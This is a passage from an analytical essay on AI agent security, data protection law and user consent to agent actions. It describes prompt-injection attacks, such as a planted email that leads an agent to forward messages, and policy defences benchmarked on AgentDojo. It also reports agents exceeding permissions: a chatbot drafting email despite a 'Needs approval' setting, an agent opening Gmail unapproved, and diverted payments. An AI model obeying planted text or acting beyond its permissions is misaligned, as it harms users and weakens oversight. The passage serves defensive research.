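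The 2025 version says in its conclusion that some classes of attack expose "genuinely new problems", without naming them. It also asks what the right security principles for a language model are, and suggests that engineers may have to treat the model as a program in some cases and as an error-prone human in others. The revised paper is more confident, and presents agent security as an instance of computer security. On telling instructions from data, the earlier wording seems more accurate, but Hardy already provides much of the needed revision. Christodorescu and colleagues say that the difference between a harmful injection and a useful change of plan depends on where the text came from and how far it changes the task. This is a question about whose authority the agent is using, which can be answered even when nobody can say whether a sentence is an instruction.

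Other researchers put more weight on what is new. Kim and colleagues call the security challenges of agents "fundamentally different" from those of traditional software, although the defences they survey include least privilege, access control and information-flow control. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) argues that agents need a distinct threat model, or account of what attackers can do, partly because an agent's real authorisation is expressed in natural language. When one agent delegates to another, the user's intent survives only as text, which every agent along the way can misread or alter. This is a good reason not to rely on the conversation to determine what an agent may do, but a weaker reason to give up on the old principles, because a reference monitor enforces permissions outside the conversation.

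### A policy for each purpose

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) take a position between the two camps. They argue that "we must rethink security designs" because agents do too many different things for fixed rules, but their design keeps the reference monitor, an ordinary program that checks each action against a policy. They change only where the policy comes from. When a user sets a task, a language model writes a policy for that task alone. The model receives the request and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as the user's contacts, but never the contents of emails, where an attacker could plant text.

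For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send messages only from the user's account, to colleagues, and with "urgent" in the subject line. It also prevented the agent from deleting anything. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the design on 20 office tasks. Over five runs, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with generated policies, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that blocked all changes.

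Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security problems to a particular employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. The generated policies blocked this unless the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. A single planted email is a limited test of security. The paper also names two fundamental limits. A policy is only as good as the generator's understanding of the user and of social norms, and a generator that cannot read the emails cannot predict which actions they will require.

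Both of them worked on a successor a year later, *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which adds policies that depend on what the agent has already done. If a user writes, "refund the person who sent me money last week", a simple list of allowed tools would have to include the payment tool, and a hijacked agent could then send any sum to anyone. A Sapien policy requires the agent to look up the transactions first, then lets it pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them. If a request refers to something the policy generator has not seen, such as a to-do list, the generator leaves a gap in the policy and fills it once the agent has fetched the list.

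*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that security is a property of an agent's behaviour over time and that checking actions one by one is not enough. For example, sending one email may be harmless even when sending a thousand is not. A monitor that keeps a record of earlier actions partly meets this criticism. It still checks every request, so it extends complete mediation and does not replace it.

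Tiffany and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, and on the longer tasks of another benchmark, Toolathlon. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy still allowed the attack. It ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo but only 62–85% on Toolathlon, where a list of allowed tools stopped about half as many. The agents completed only a few percent fewer tasks than they did without restrictions. This is a much better tradeoff between security and task completion than the 2025 prototype offered.

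Enforcement itself can be very strong. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) runs each agent and each tool in its own compartment on an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Researchers have mathematically proved parts of the kernel's behaviour correct. An agent can use a tool only if it holds a capability for it, as Hardy proposed. On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%, with no significant loss of completed tasks. When the attacker also controlled the agent's code, the kernel blocked 73% of attacks. Some attacks in the first test presumably failed because the model did not follow the planted text, so the 27% that the kernel did not block is the better measure of what the permissions alone fail to stop. Alhindi also took the permissions from the benchmark's own solutions to each task, so the results depend on somebody already knowing the right policy.

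A policy made for the wrong setting can be almost useless. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system that learns rules from examples of normal tasks and attacks. On one benchmark, agents completed about 77% of tasks with no defence, 60% with rules learned from that benchmark, and 10% with rules learned from a different one.

Even a policy that fits can miss attacks that resemble the user's own task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) examines 18 failures of a system that restricts agents by type of action. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as a change to a scheduled payment, so the restriction could not separate the two. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into automatic checks on an agent's actions. By the benchmark's scoring, attacks on banking tasks succeeded 44–47% of the time against unprotected agents and never with the checks in place. But attackers still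 diverted payments to people the user had paid before, which the scoring did not count. In a test on travel tasks, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid it.

These failures come from policies that left out some of what their makers wanted, and a more secure kernel would not have prevented them. In Alhindi's example of an accounts department staffed by agents, an agent with the authority to approve payments can approve a false invoice, and no check on its authority will detect this. A human clerk in the same job could do the same.

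## The argument that data protection law already covers agents

Data protection law makes an employer responsible for how its clerks handle customers' records. European regulators take the same view of agents. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's January 2026 report, says that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for personal information even if they try to blame an agent for an error. Developers and deployers may not fully control what an agent does, but they still choose whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

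On 13 November the ICO applied this view to online advertising, where companies have begun using agents to choose audiences and adjust campaigns. *AdTech 3.0* (2026) concludes that language models and agents "don't create a new set of data protection requirements", though they can change how organisations need to understand and apply the existing ones. An advertiser cannot transfer its responsibility by letting an agent run the campaign. It also needs evidence about its suppliers' data sources, purposes and controls, because labels and contractual assurances are not enough by themselves.

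Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different argument. Its paper *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) treats an agent as a means of handling personal data that an organisation chooses, as it might choose a database. The organisation also chooses how much autonomy the agent has, from only proposing actions to acting while a person watches. Because the organisation made that choice, it can't use the agent's autonomy as an excuse for breaking data protection law.

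These publications show how the authorities read the law, but they do not bind a court. According to *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, the ICO's January report expressly says it is not guidance. The AEPD calls its text an introductory study. Regulators are also working on the subject together. In November 2026 the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agentic AI, which France's authority, the CNIL, lists in *AI and Education*.

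### Controllers and processors

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller has most of the duties, including telling people what happens to their data. An agent's user, its provider, the developer of its model and the providers of its tools may all influence the outcome, so it is less obvious who has decided what.

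The AEPD first asks what role each company would have if a person did the same work without an agent. It then accounts for any further processing that the agent's components cause. The table lists its main cases.

| What happens | Role of the outside company |
|---|---|
| The agent looks up opening hours without revealing who is asking | None |
| The agent sends text containing no personal data to a service that keeps a history for that user | Processor |
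| The agent sends personal data to an outside language model as part of the task | Processor |
| The agent fetches personal data from another body's records | Separate controller |
| A hospital's agent sends a patient's treatment costs to the insurer | Separate controller |
| Another company provides the whole agent as a service | Processor |

Suppose an employer uses an agent to book a dinner for its staff. Under this scheme, the employer is the controller, and the employee who types the request acts for the employer. The agent's provider is a processor, and so is the model's developer if the provider sends it the data. The restaurant decides for itself how to manage its bookings, so it is a separate controller. If the developer also keeps the request for training its next model, it has its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use.

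The argument is weakest on the provider's role. According to the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, processors can make day-to-day decisions about the processing, such as those about hardware, computing resources and security, but not overarching ones. An agent's provider may also decide what the agent remembers, which tools it prefers and when it asks for permission. Those decisions affect whose data goes where, so the provider looks more like a controller. If the provider and the employer jointly determine the purposes and means of the processing, they are joint controllers. They must agree on who does what, though their shares of responsibility need not be equal.

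The ICO lists the allocation of these roles among the novel risks of agents. *Rise of the helpful machines*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, also calls the question novel, and *Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, begins its analysis with who determines the purposes and means. But the uncertainty is about which company has the duty. Nobody proposes that the agent itself has it, and a company keeps its own duties even if its supplier has duties too. In practice, though, if two companies each believe the other is the controller, both may fail to carry out a controller's duties.

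Agents that choose their own services create another difficulty, because the GDPR requires a contract between a controller and each processor. If an agent finds a translation service in the middle of a task and sends it a customer's letter, it has in effect engaged a processor without one. The argument that agents fall short in several ways at once relied on cases like this, but in such cases the controller has clearly broken data protection law. The AEPD's remedy is to restrict the agent to an approved list of services whose terms the organisation has reviewed. It adds that an agent could help by automatically checking for changes in suppliers' terms.

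### When a private person runs the agent

The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activities, though it does apply to companies that supply the means for them. The AEPD's guide leaves domestic use aside, noting only that it may also have legal implications. This is a large omission, because many agents are personal assistants.

Suppose a private user asks an agent to book a dinner with a friend, and the agent sends the friend's dietary condition to three restaurants. The user is probably exempt from the GDPR. Each restaurant is responsible for what it does with the data it receives. If the agent's provider only carries out the user's instructions, it resembles a processor, but the user it acts for has no duties, so it is unclear who has to tell the friend. If the provider decides for itself how the agent uses the data, it is a controller, with a controller's duties.

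The ICO puts much of the responsibility on suppliers because it doubts that members of the public could maintain rules for an agent without help, or deal with problems when the agent works quickly on complicated tasks. It says suppliers should put good governance in place before they sell an agent, and make sure it suits its customers and their tasks.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU authority for a number of global technology companies. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training*, dated 4 December 2026, reports on recent talks with them. Several of the companies had planned to extract data from private message services, through people's use of agents and similar tools, and to train AI models on it. They have now given clear commitments not to train on private communications. The Commission considers such training a serious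 intrusion on users and non-users, and says that it does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about training on special category data, which includes health data, and talks on that subject continue.

The statement also raises the issue of bystanders, people who never dealt with an agent but whose data or interests it affects. Someone who writes to an agent's user probably doesn't know that an agent may read the message. The Data Protection Commission reminds people that they can opt out of model training, but bystanders can hardly opt out if they don't know the agent exists. A commitment that covers all private communications protects them better than an opt-out setting would.

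The commitments concern only training, so they do not settle whether an agent may read a friend's message to answer it, or who must tell the friend. They do show that regulators can use existing law to stop a practice before it starts. But they are weaker evidence that regulators can do the same for steps an agent chooses for itself, because a company's managers decide in advance whether to train a model on messages.

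### Purposes and necessary data

Purpose limitation requires an organisation to specify why it collects personal data and bars it from using the data for incompatible purposes. Data minimisation limits the data to what the stated purposes require. Both principles seem to conflict with an agent that decides as it goes what to do and what to read.

The law requires an organisation to specify a purpose but not a list of steps, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. If a company's purpose is to book staff travel, its AI agent can compare airlines in any order without departing from that purpose, just as a human travel agent can. The ICO is more worried that organisations will set purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do. A purpose such as "helping staff with their work" would exclude very little. The ICO also wants organisations to specify a purpose for each stage, from development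 to use.

Cases are harder when a step uses data collected for another reason. Suppose the travel agent opens an employee's sick-leave file to find out whether they need a wheelchair-accessible hotel. The ICO foresees agents repurposing information in this way, or looking for new personal information without the person's knowledge. The AEPD says a controller must inform people before using their data for a new purpose. The principle therefore applies to the agent's behaviour, but the employer can follow it only if it knows beforehand what the agent is about to do. A fixed block on sick-leave files would avoid the problem, but the agent would then book some unsuitable hotels.

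The AEPD illustrates data minimisation with the task of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the list, which would expose everyone on it. It could instead ask the organiser about that one employee, or use a cryptographic method that confirms the answer without exposing anyone's data. The AEPD observes that a person doing the check would have the same choice. How much data is exposed depends on how the organisation designs the task and what instructions it gives.

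Similar choices apply to an agent's memory. A customer-service agent may give better answers if it keeps a record of past complaints, but the AEPD asks whether the record has to include customers' personal data. An agent can often store which repair a fault needs without storing who reported it.

The ICO says that organisations should not give an agent access to data just because it might be useful later. It compares the necessary controls to least privilege, and both are hard to apply because an agent's needs change with its task. Many of the companies and experts it consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can reach for a specific purpose, and some suggested widening its access as it proves reliable. Others preferred wider access from the start because context improves an agent's performance. The ICO doesn't accept that data is "necessary" whenever it is helpful, a reading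 under which minimisation would rule out very little. But it admits that it is unclear which technical measures will let agents achieve their goals while processing data appropriately.

### Legal bases other than consent

Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal bases for processing personal data, though much of the criticism of privacy law concerns it. The others include performing a contract with the person, complying with a legal duty and pursuing legitimate interests. A hotel, for example, doesn't need a guest's consent to record the name on a booking.

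The AEPD argues that an organisation needs no new legal basis if the agent causes no additional processing. Its example is an agent that replaces the employee who arranged travel and uses the same services. The agent may reduce the data involved, because the websites can no longer profile that employee through cookies. If the agent does cause additional processing, the organisation needs a legal basis for it. To rely on legitimate interests, it must identify the interest clearly, show that the processing is necessary, and check that the interests or rights of the people concerned do not override its own. The AEPD accepts this basis for the extra cybersecurity processing that an agent requires, as long as it is necessary and proportionate.

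Legitimate interests could also justify processing some bystanders' data. For example, a company may be able to have an agent sort its email without the consent of the customers who write to it, though it still has to tell them how it uses their data.

An ordinary legitimate interest is not enough for special category data, which the GDPR prohibits using unless one of a list of further conditions applies. In the dinner example, a note that someone has coeliac disease is health data and falls under this rule. Explicit consent is one of the permitted conditions, so consent matters again for some of the data where a mistake would do the most harm. But the ICO expects explicit consent to be difficult to obtain for agents unless people have a genuine choice, such as a service that also works without the sensitive data. Complicated data flows make it harder to explain what will happen to the data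 and to remove it if someone withdraws consent. An agent may also infer sensitive facts that nobody asked it to find. The ICO tells organisations to assess that possibility in advance and either meet the legal conditions or restrict the agent's ability to make such inferences.

Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Mason Hayes & Curran give decisions on loan and job applications as examples. An agent may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person affected has given explicit consent. That person must also be able to contest the decision. Many uses of agents fall outside the article. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests.

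### The "fundamental mismatch" argument

*When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen, 2026) argues that agents defy the "foundational assumptions" of the GDPR and its Californian counterpart. These laws assume that people can give workable consent, that organisations can fix purposes in advance, and that personal data can be distinguished from non-personal data. The paper argues that consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine an agent's intent beforehand, and that the distinction between personal and non-personal data breaks down when agents draw on so much context.

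The regulators' strongest reply concerns purposes. The purpose that matters legally is the organisation's, and the ICO denies that agents will have any intent of their own in the next two to five years. Even if they did, the organisation could still have its own purpose, just as a company that hires a courier has a definite purpose whether or not it can predict the courier's plans.

The objection is stronger for a general-purpose agent that does whatever its users ask, because its deployer may be unable to state a purpose that is both accurate and specific. The ICO says the organisation must still have a clear purpose. This keeps the principle intact, but it may rule out the open-ended use that makes such an agent attractive. If it does, Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen are right that the law and the technology conflict, but "obsolete" seems the wrong word for a rule that still prohibits that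 use.

The regulators note that organisations can often rely on a legal basis other than consent. When they do need consent, the AEPD suggests letting people set it separately for different categories of data, processing and recipients, and change it at any time. Neither point explains how someone can give informed and specific consent to steps the agent has not yet chosen.

The regulators have not replied directly about the line between personal and non-personal data, and the AEPD's own scheme depends on that line. Under the scheme, a service that only supplies opening hours has no data protection role as long as it cannot link the request to a user. Suppose an agent asks a service for the opening hours of a dialysis clinic, and later asks the same service for a restaurant table near an employee's home. Neither request contains a name, but together they might reveal who is ill. The organisation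 can apply the AEPD's condition correctly if it knows what the service can combine, but it may not know this, and the agent's provider may not either.

The ICO comes closest to an answer by treating what an agent infers about a person as personal information. In *AdTech 3.0*, it tells organisations to understand which inferences influence the advertising people see. This prevents companies from treating an inference as non-personal merely because nobody supplied it. It does not address the opposite worry, that if an agent can connect almost any fact to somebody, almost all data may become personal. The distinction between personal and non-personal data would then no longer help organisations decide where to concentrate their efforts. Of the three assumptions, this one is the most likely to need a revised concept.

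### Assigning a duty and performing it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Regulators mainly explain whether the law assigns a duty to somebody, while their critics often ask whether anyone could carry it out. The law can clearly assign a duty that nobody can carry out with the available tools.

The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose AI agent assesses a prospective tenant using incorrect information. The tenant has a right to have the error corrected, and the company has a duty to correct it. The company can probably find the error if the agent used a few approved sources, but it may be unable to find the error or its effects if the agent searched a vast number of datasets and drew further conclusions from them. Complete records would solve most of this problem, so the right to correction itself doesn't need to change.

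Supervision has a similar problem. Tools exist for reviewing what an agent does, but the ICO says it is unclear whether organisations can effectively monitor a growing number of agents. They may have to use other agents as supervisors, which would then need monitoring too. The AEPD says more bluntly that unpredictable behaviour over many steps "breaks many of the classic guarantees" of security, accountability and compliance. It attributes the problem to builders not controlling their systems' sources, services, software versions and memory, and denies that it is inherent in agents. But it acknowledges that agents' complexity makes such control harder to maintain.

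The regulators say that an organisation that cannot perform its duties should restrict the agent or do without it. Under the AEPD's minimum security test, called the Rule of 2, an agent needs further safeguards if it reads material from uncontrolled sources, has access to sensitive information and takes action automatically. An assistant that receives email from strangers, searches its owner's files and sends replies unsupervised does all three, and the AEPD says that organisations should not allow this configuration. It would accept the assistant if a person approved each reply, although this would take up some of the time the assistant was meant to save.

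Lawmakers are still adding duties. In *The ADM moment* (2026), Min argues that privacy law will govern agents more than AI-specific laws will, and cites new rules on automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose how computer programs use personal information in decisions that significantly affect people. From January 2027, California will enforce rules requiring businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to give notice beforehand, offer an opt-out or a human appeal, and explain the outcome. The new rules support the regulators' view that the duties belong to organisations, but they also suggest lawmakers did not think the existing duties were enough.

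## Consent when the later actions are not known

Regulators have not explained how anyone can consent to steps that an agent has not yet chosen. Jenkins and colleagues trace the difficulty to the usual model of consent as a single event, in which a person agrees to an action, the action happens, and the consent ends. An agent may turn one request into dozens of actions, and the person has to agree before anyone knows what most of them will be.

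### What valid consent requires

Ethicists usually hold that consent counts only if the person is capable of deciding, understands what they are agreeing to and agrees voluntarily. The GDPR's conditions are similar. Under Article 4(11), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a statement or a clear action. Article 7 requires organisations to be able to prove that they obtained consent. People can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing.

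The law doesn't require an organisation to tell an agent's user about every step in advance, which would be impossible. Article 13 of the GDPR lets the organisation name categories of recipients, such as restaurants, rather than each one, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people who ask later are generally entitled to the actual names. A user can therefore give informed consent to an agent's limits if they know what kinds of data it may send, to what kinds of recipient and why. If nobody has set any limits, the organisation has nothing definite to tell the user.

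Specific consent needs a definite purpose, such as "book dinner for two tonight" rather than "look after my social life". Even then, agreeing to a purpose does not mean agreeing to every way of achieving it. For example, a person who asks a friend to find them a table has not agreed that the friend may give out their home address.

Consent isn't freely given if refusing would leave the person much worse off. Article 7 of the GDPR treats consent as suspect when a company makes a service depend on agreeing to data uses the service doesn't need, as when a calendar agent won't start without access to its user's whole mailbox. Delegation adds a less obvious pressure. If an agent stops halfway through a dinner booking at seven in the evening to ask for the user's address, a user who might well have refused before the task began may have to agree or go without dinner.

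### Twelve disclosures for one dinner

In the booking example, three restaurants each receive the user's name, phone number, address and dietary condition, and only the third accepts the booking. Eight of the twelve disclosures therefore go to restaurants that did not accept it.

Suppose the user asked for "a table nearby tonight" and had earlier mentioned the dietary condition so that restaurants could cater for it. The table lists what the request plausibly covers.

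| Item | The two restaurants that declined | The restaurant that accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Doubtful | Covered |
| Phone number | Doubtful | Covered |
| Dietary condition | Doubtful | Covered |
| Address | Not covered | Not covered |

The request covers three of the twelve disclosures. It does not cover the three addresses, because a restaurant doesn't need to know where its diners live. Whether it covers the other six is doubtful. The user wanted a table and must have expected some restaurants to be full, which is a reason to count those six as covered. But the agent could have asked each restaurant whether it had a table and could cater for the condition, without saying who was asking. It would then have made only three disclosures. Some online booking forms require a name and number before they show whether a table is free, and the agent would have to skip those restaurants or check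 with the user.

The ordinary concept of consent works fairly well here. Six of the twelve verdicts are clear, and the other six are doubtful because the request was vague, as it would have been with a human assistant. The law is stricter about the dietary condition, because consent to the use of health data must be explicit and a request for dinner alone does not give explicit consent.

Suppose the user withdraws consent after the second restaurant declines. This prevents the four disclosures to the third restaurant, though the user loses the dinner, and it can't reverse the eight disclosures the agent has already made. Under Article 7, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. The user can ask the two restaurants to erase the data, but only if they know which restaurants they were, and an agent that reports only the final booking won't have told them. Even if the restaurants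 erase the data, staff who have read about the condition will still know about it.

Withdrawing consent has always affected only future actions. A patient who changes their mind after the first of two operations can't undo the first. The main difference with an agent is speed. It could make all eight disclosures in a few seconds, before the user had any reason to reconsider, so the right to withdraw protects the user less even though the right itself hasn't changed. Limiting how many restaurants the agent may try before reporting back would restore some of that protection.

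### Other agents and other people

Withdrawing consent is harder when agents delegate to one another. Suppose the user's assistant passes the booking to a second agent, which contacts the restaurants. If the user cancels, the message has to reach both agents, and Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent that misses it may carry on as if the consent still held. Permissions could be made to expire, so that an agent that misses the cancellation can use a ten-minute permission for ten minutes at most. Every agent could also be required to check with the user's assistant before each disclosure, though the task would then stop whenever the assistant was offline. These measures make withdrawal easier to carry out, but they do not change what it means or recover data that a restaurant has stored.

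Someone who organises a dinner for six colleagues can't consent to an agent's use of their dietary conditions, because each condition is that colleague's own data. The agent can leave out the condition of anyone who objects, but it can't do this when the data are intertwined, for example when five members of a group chat want an agent to summarise it and the sixth does not. Jenkins and colleagues say that such cases need group consent and negotiation protocols. A vote might be a fair way to decide, but calling the result consent would change the concept, because a person could then "consent" to something they had refused.

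Bystanders usually have no chance to refuse because, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission pointed out, they may not know that an agent is reading their messages. An agent could try to infer their wishes from its user's, but some evidence suggests this would work badly. In *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 people whether they would be comfortable with various disclosures. Each participant took the part of the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. When the sender's AI agent did the sharing, participants were warier of identifying details and agreed less with one another. The scenarios were hypothetical and all involved sharing that breaks ordinary privacy norms, so people may differ less over routine messages. An organisation may have another legal basis for processing a bystander's data, but it can't claim the bystander's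 consent.

### Why asking at every step fails

If the problem is that users agree too early, an agent could ask again before each action. For the dinner, it would ask up to twelve times. Coding agents have worked roughly like this for some time, so there is good evidence of what happens.

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

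Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. Low stakes might explain why so few refused, but they don't easily explain why the share fell as sessions went on.

Independent studies support this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Just under half of the respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse. One interviewee said clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

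Users can also be unable to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases an action was approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A user who approves it takes the clear affirmative action that the GDPR requires, but is not informed about what the script will do. Asking at every step can therefore produce many records of consent but very little valid consent.

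Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they let the agent approve more of its own actions but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. This suits programming, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file, but it suits personal data less well, because interrupting an agent after it has sent the user's address to a restaurant does not take the address back.

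### What products offer and enforce

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposals for permissions that individual users can set and tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026.

| Agent | What the user could control | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved its own actions |
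| Claude Cowork | Access to folders | Old sessions kept their access, and users couldn't revoke it within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Each action that needs a permission | Users couldn't approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing in its remote browser | It opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required |
| Codex | Each action, or automated review | Automated review applied to every tool in a session or to none |

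The Claude result is the most troubling for consent. Michael and Roesner had chosen "Needs approval" for email drafts, but the chatbot wrote one without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. An unwanted draft does little harm, but someone who relies on a setting that the product doesn't follow has not given informed consent. Cowork fails a different condition for consent, because withdrawing was much harder than agreeing.

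Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Twelve of the 21 require little effort from users, eleven define their rules formally, and twelve enforce their rules without leaving the decision to an AI model, but none fully does all three.

In August Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. This uses an AI classifier to allow actions it judges safe and block those it judges risky. In the experiment where testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, the classifier stopped 89%. On that evidence, it protects users much better than their own approvals do. But users no longer agree to each action, which is a loss if the purpose of consent is autonomy.

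### Narrower permissions and fewer questions

A permission can limit the task, the time and the recipients, applying the idea behind least privilege to consent. For the dinner, it might let the agent ask up to three nearby restaurants before eight o'clock and share the user's name, phone number and dietary condition only with one that has a free table. The user could understand and agree to these limits without knowing which restaurant would accept.

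People use such limits if the design makes it easy. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a design that reuses an approval only within stated boundaries, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. Of its 16 participants, 13 said they normally clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with the new design.

A larger experiment was less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused each action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI model referred to them, and the model let the rest through. Members of a third group each set rules in advance for spending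 money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The third group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on everything and 54% for the group with the AI model. Only the difference from the group that decided on everything remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Yan added some participants to the third group without random assignment. The result was weak mainly because participants mostly avoided deciding. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they usually said yes.

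Yan counts an action as excessive if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant was happy to allow it. In the third group, all 31 people who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm a flight approved it, and few would call that a failure of consent. It is more worrying that 17 of 23 let the agent read private messages.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to ask users only when the agent departs from the expected path, but they leave open how large a departure should trigger a question. In White's *Considerations for tackling agentic AI risks*, Anthropic's Ashley Zlatinov proposes always asking in high-risk areas and letting users adjust the requirement elsewhere. Yan's second group partly tests both ideas, because the model referred all seven excessive actions to participants and let eight of the other eleven proceed without their approval. Participants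 still approved 46% of the excessive actions. Asking fewer, better-chosen questions reduces the burden on users, but they may still approve actions that are excessive.

Users could also approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes existing systems that work this way. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan just because they want a better one. A plan for the dinner would help only if it covered what to do after a refusal.

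For sensitive steps, Jenkins and colleagues suggest authentication instead of a yes-or-no question. A user might have to give a fingerprint before the agent sends health data. This shows who agreed, and the extra effort may interrupt the habit of clicking. But it doesn't show that the user understood the request, and it would become another habit if agents asked for it often. Agents could reserve it for access to sensitive data and full administrator access, which 61.7% and 56.1% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey, respectively, said they would never give an agent.

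### Predicting what a person would allow

An agent that could predict its user's decisions would have little need to ask for permission. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts a person's permission decisions from their past decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% on the decisions it was most confident about. Including a person's decisions from only one to four earlier tasks markedly improved its accuracy.

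*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious system, ARIEL, which decides only if an earlier decision settles the new one and otherwise asks the user. For instance, if a user has let a bank see their full social security number, ARIEL infers that the same bank may see part of it for the same purpose.

Two other studies tested how well general language models predict such choices. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a person's answers in six earlier scenarios, while *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave them only a person's background information and stated attitudes.

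| Study | Basis of the prediction | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Past decisions, plus those of similar people | 85.1% correct, or 66.9% without the person's own history |
| Flemings and colleagues | Past decisions that settle the new one | With large models, F1 scores of 84–87 for approvals and 88–94 for refusals, leaving 24–47% of requests to the user |
| Guo and colleagues | Answers in six earlier scenarios | 72.45% correct |
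| Flemings and Annavaram | Demographics, experience and attitudes | 40.4% correct |

An F1 score combines the share of a system's approvals (or refusals) that were right with the share of people's actual approvals (or refusals) that it found. The results are not directly comparable. Guo and colleagues' participants said yes about half the time, so guessing would score about 50%, whereas most questions in *PrivacySIM* offered four or five answers. ARIEL's test data came from surveys about smart speakers and student records, not AI agents. Still, people's past decisions look far more useful for prediction than their stated attitudes. At 85.1% accuracy, a predictor would get about two of the dinner's twelve disclosures wrong.

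Past decisions can be poor. When participants in Wu and colleagues' study mistakenly thought a task needed certain data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that learned from those decisions would learn to share data that tasks don't need.

A prediction of what someone would have said is not consent, however accurate it is, because the GDPR requires a statement or clear action by the person. A user could, within limits, consent to the predictor itself and ask it to decide small matters on their behalf. That would be real consent, but the user would still be delegating the later decisions rather than making them.

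### Doctors, trustees and human agents

People have long authorised others, such as surgeons and estate agents, to act for them without approving every step. If consent can cover unforeseen steps in those cases, it should also be able to cover unforeseen steps taken by an AI agent.

This is a good argument that consent doesn't require full knowledge of the future, but these arrangements don't rely on consent alone. A person who acts for a client generally has to follow instructions, put the client's interests first, keep information confidential and account for what they did. An estate agent who secretly took a commission from the buyer would normally have to hand it over to the client. Doctors need a licence and must follow professional rules, and patients can sue them for negligence. Clients and patients can leave the details open because the agent or doctor can be held responsible for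 them.

Trustees are a weaker precedent because their powers usually come from the document that set up the trust, and the beneficiary may be a child who has agreed to nothing. The trustee's duties take the place of the beneficiary's consent.

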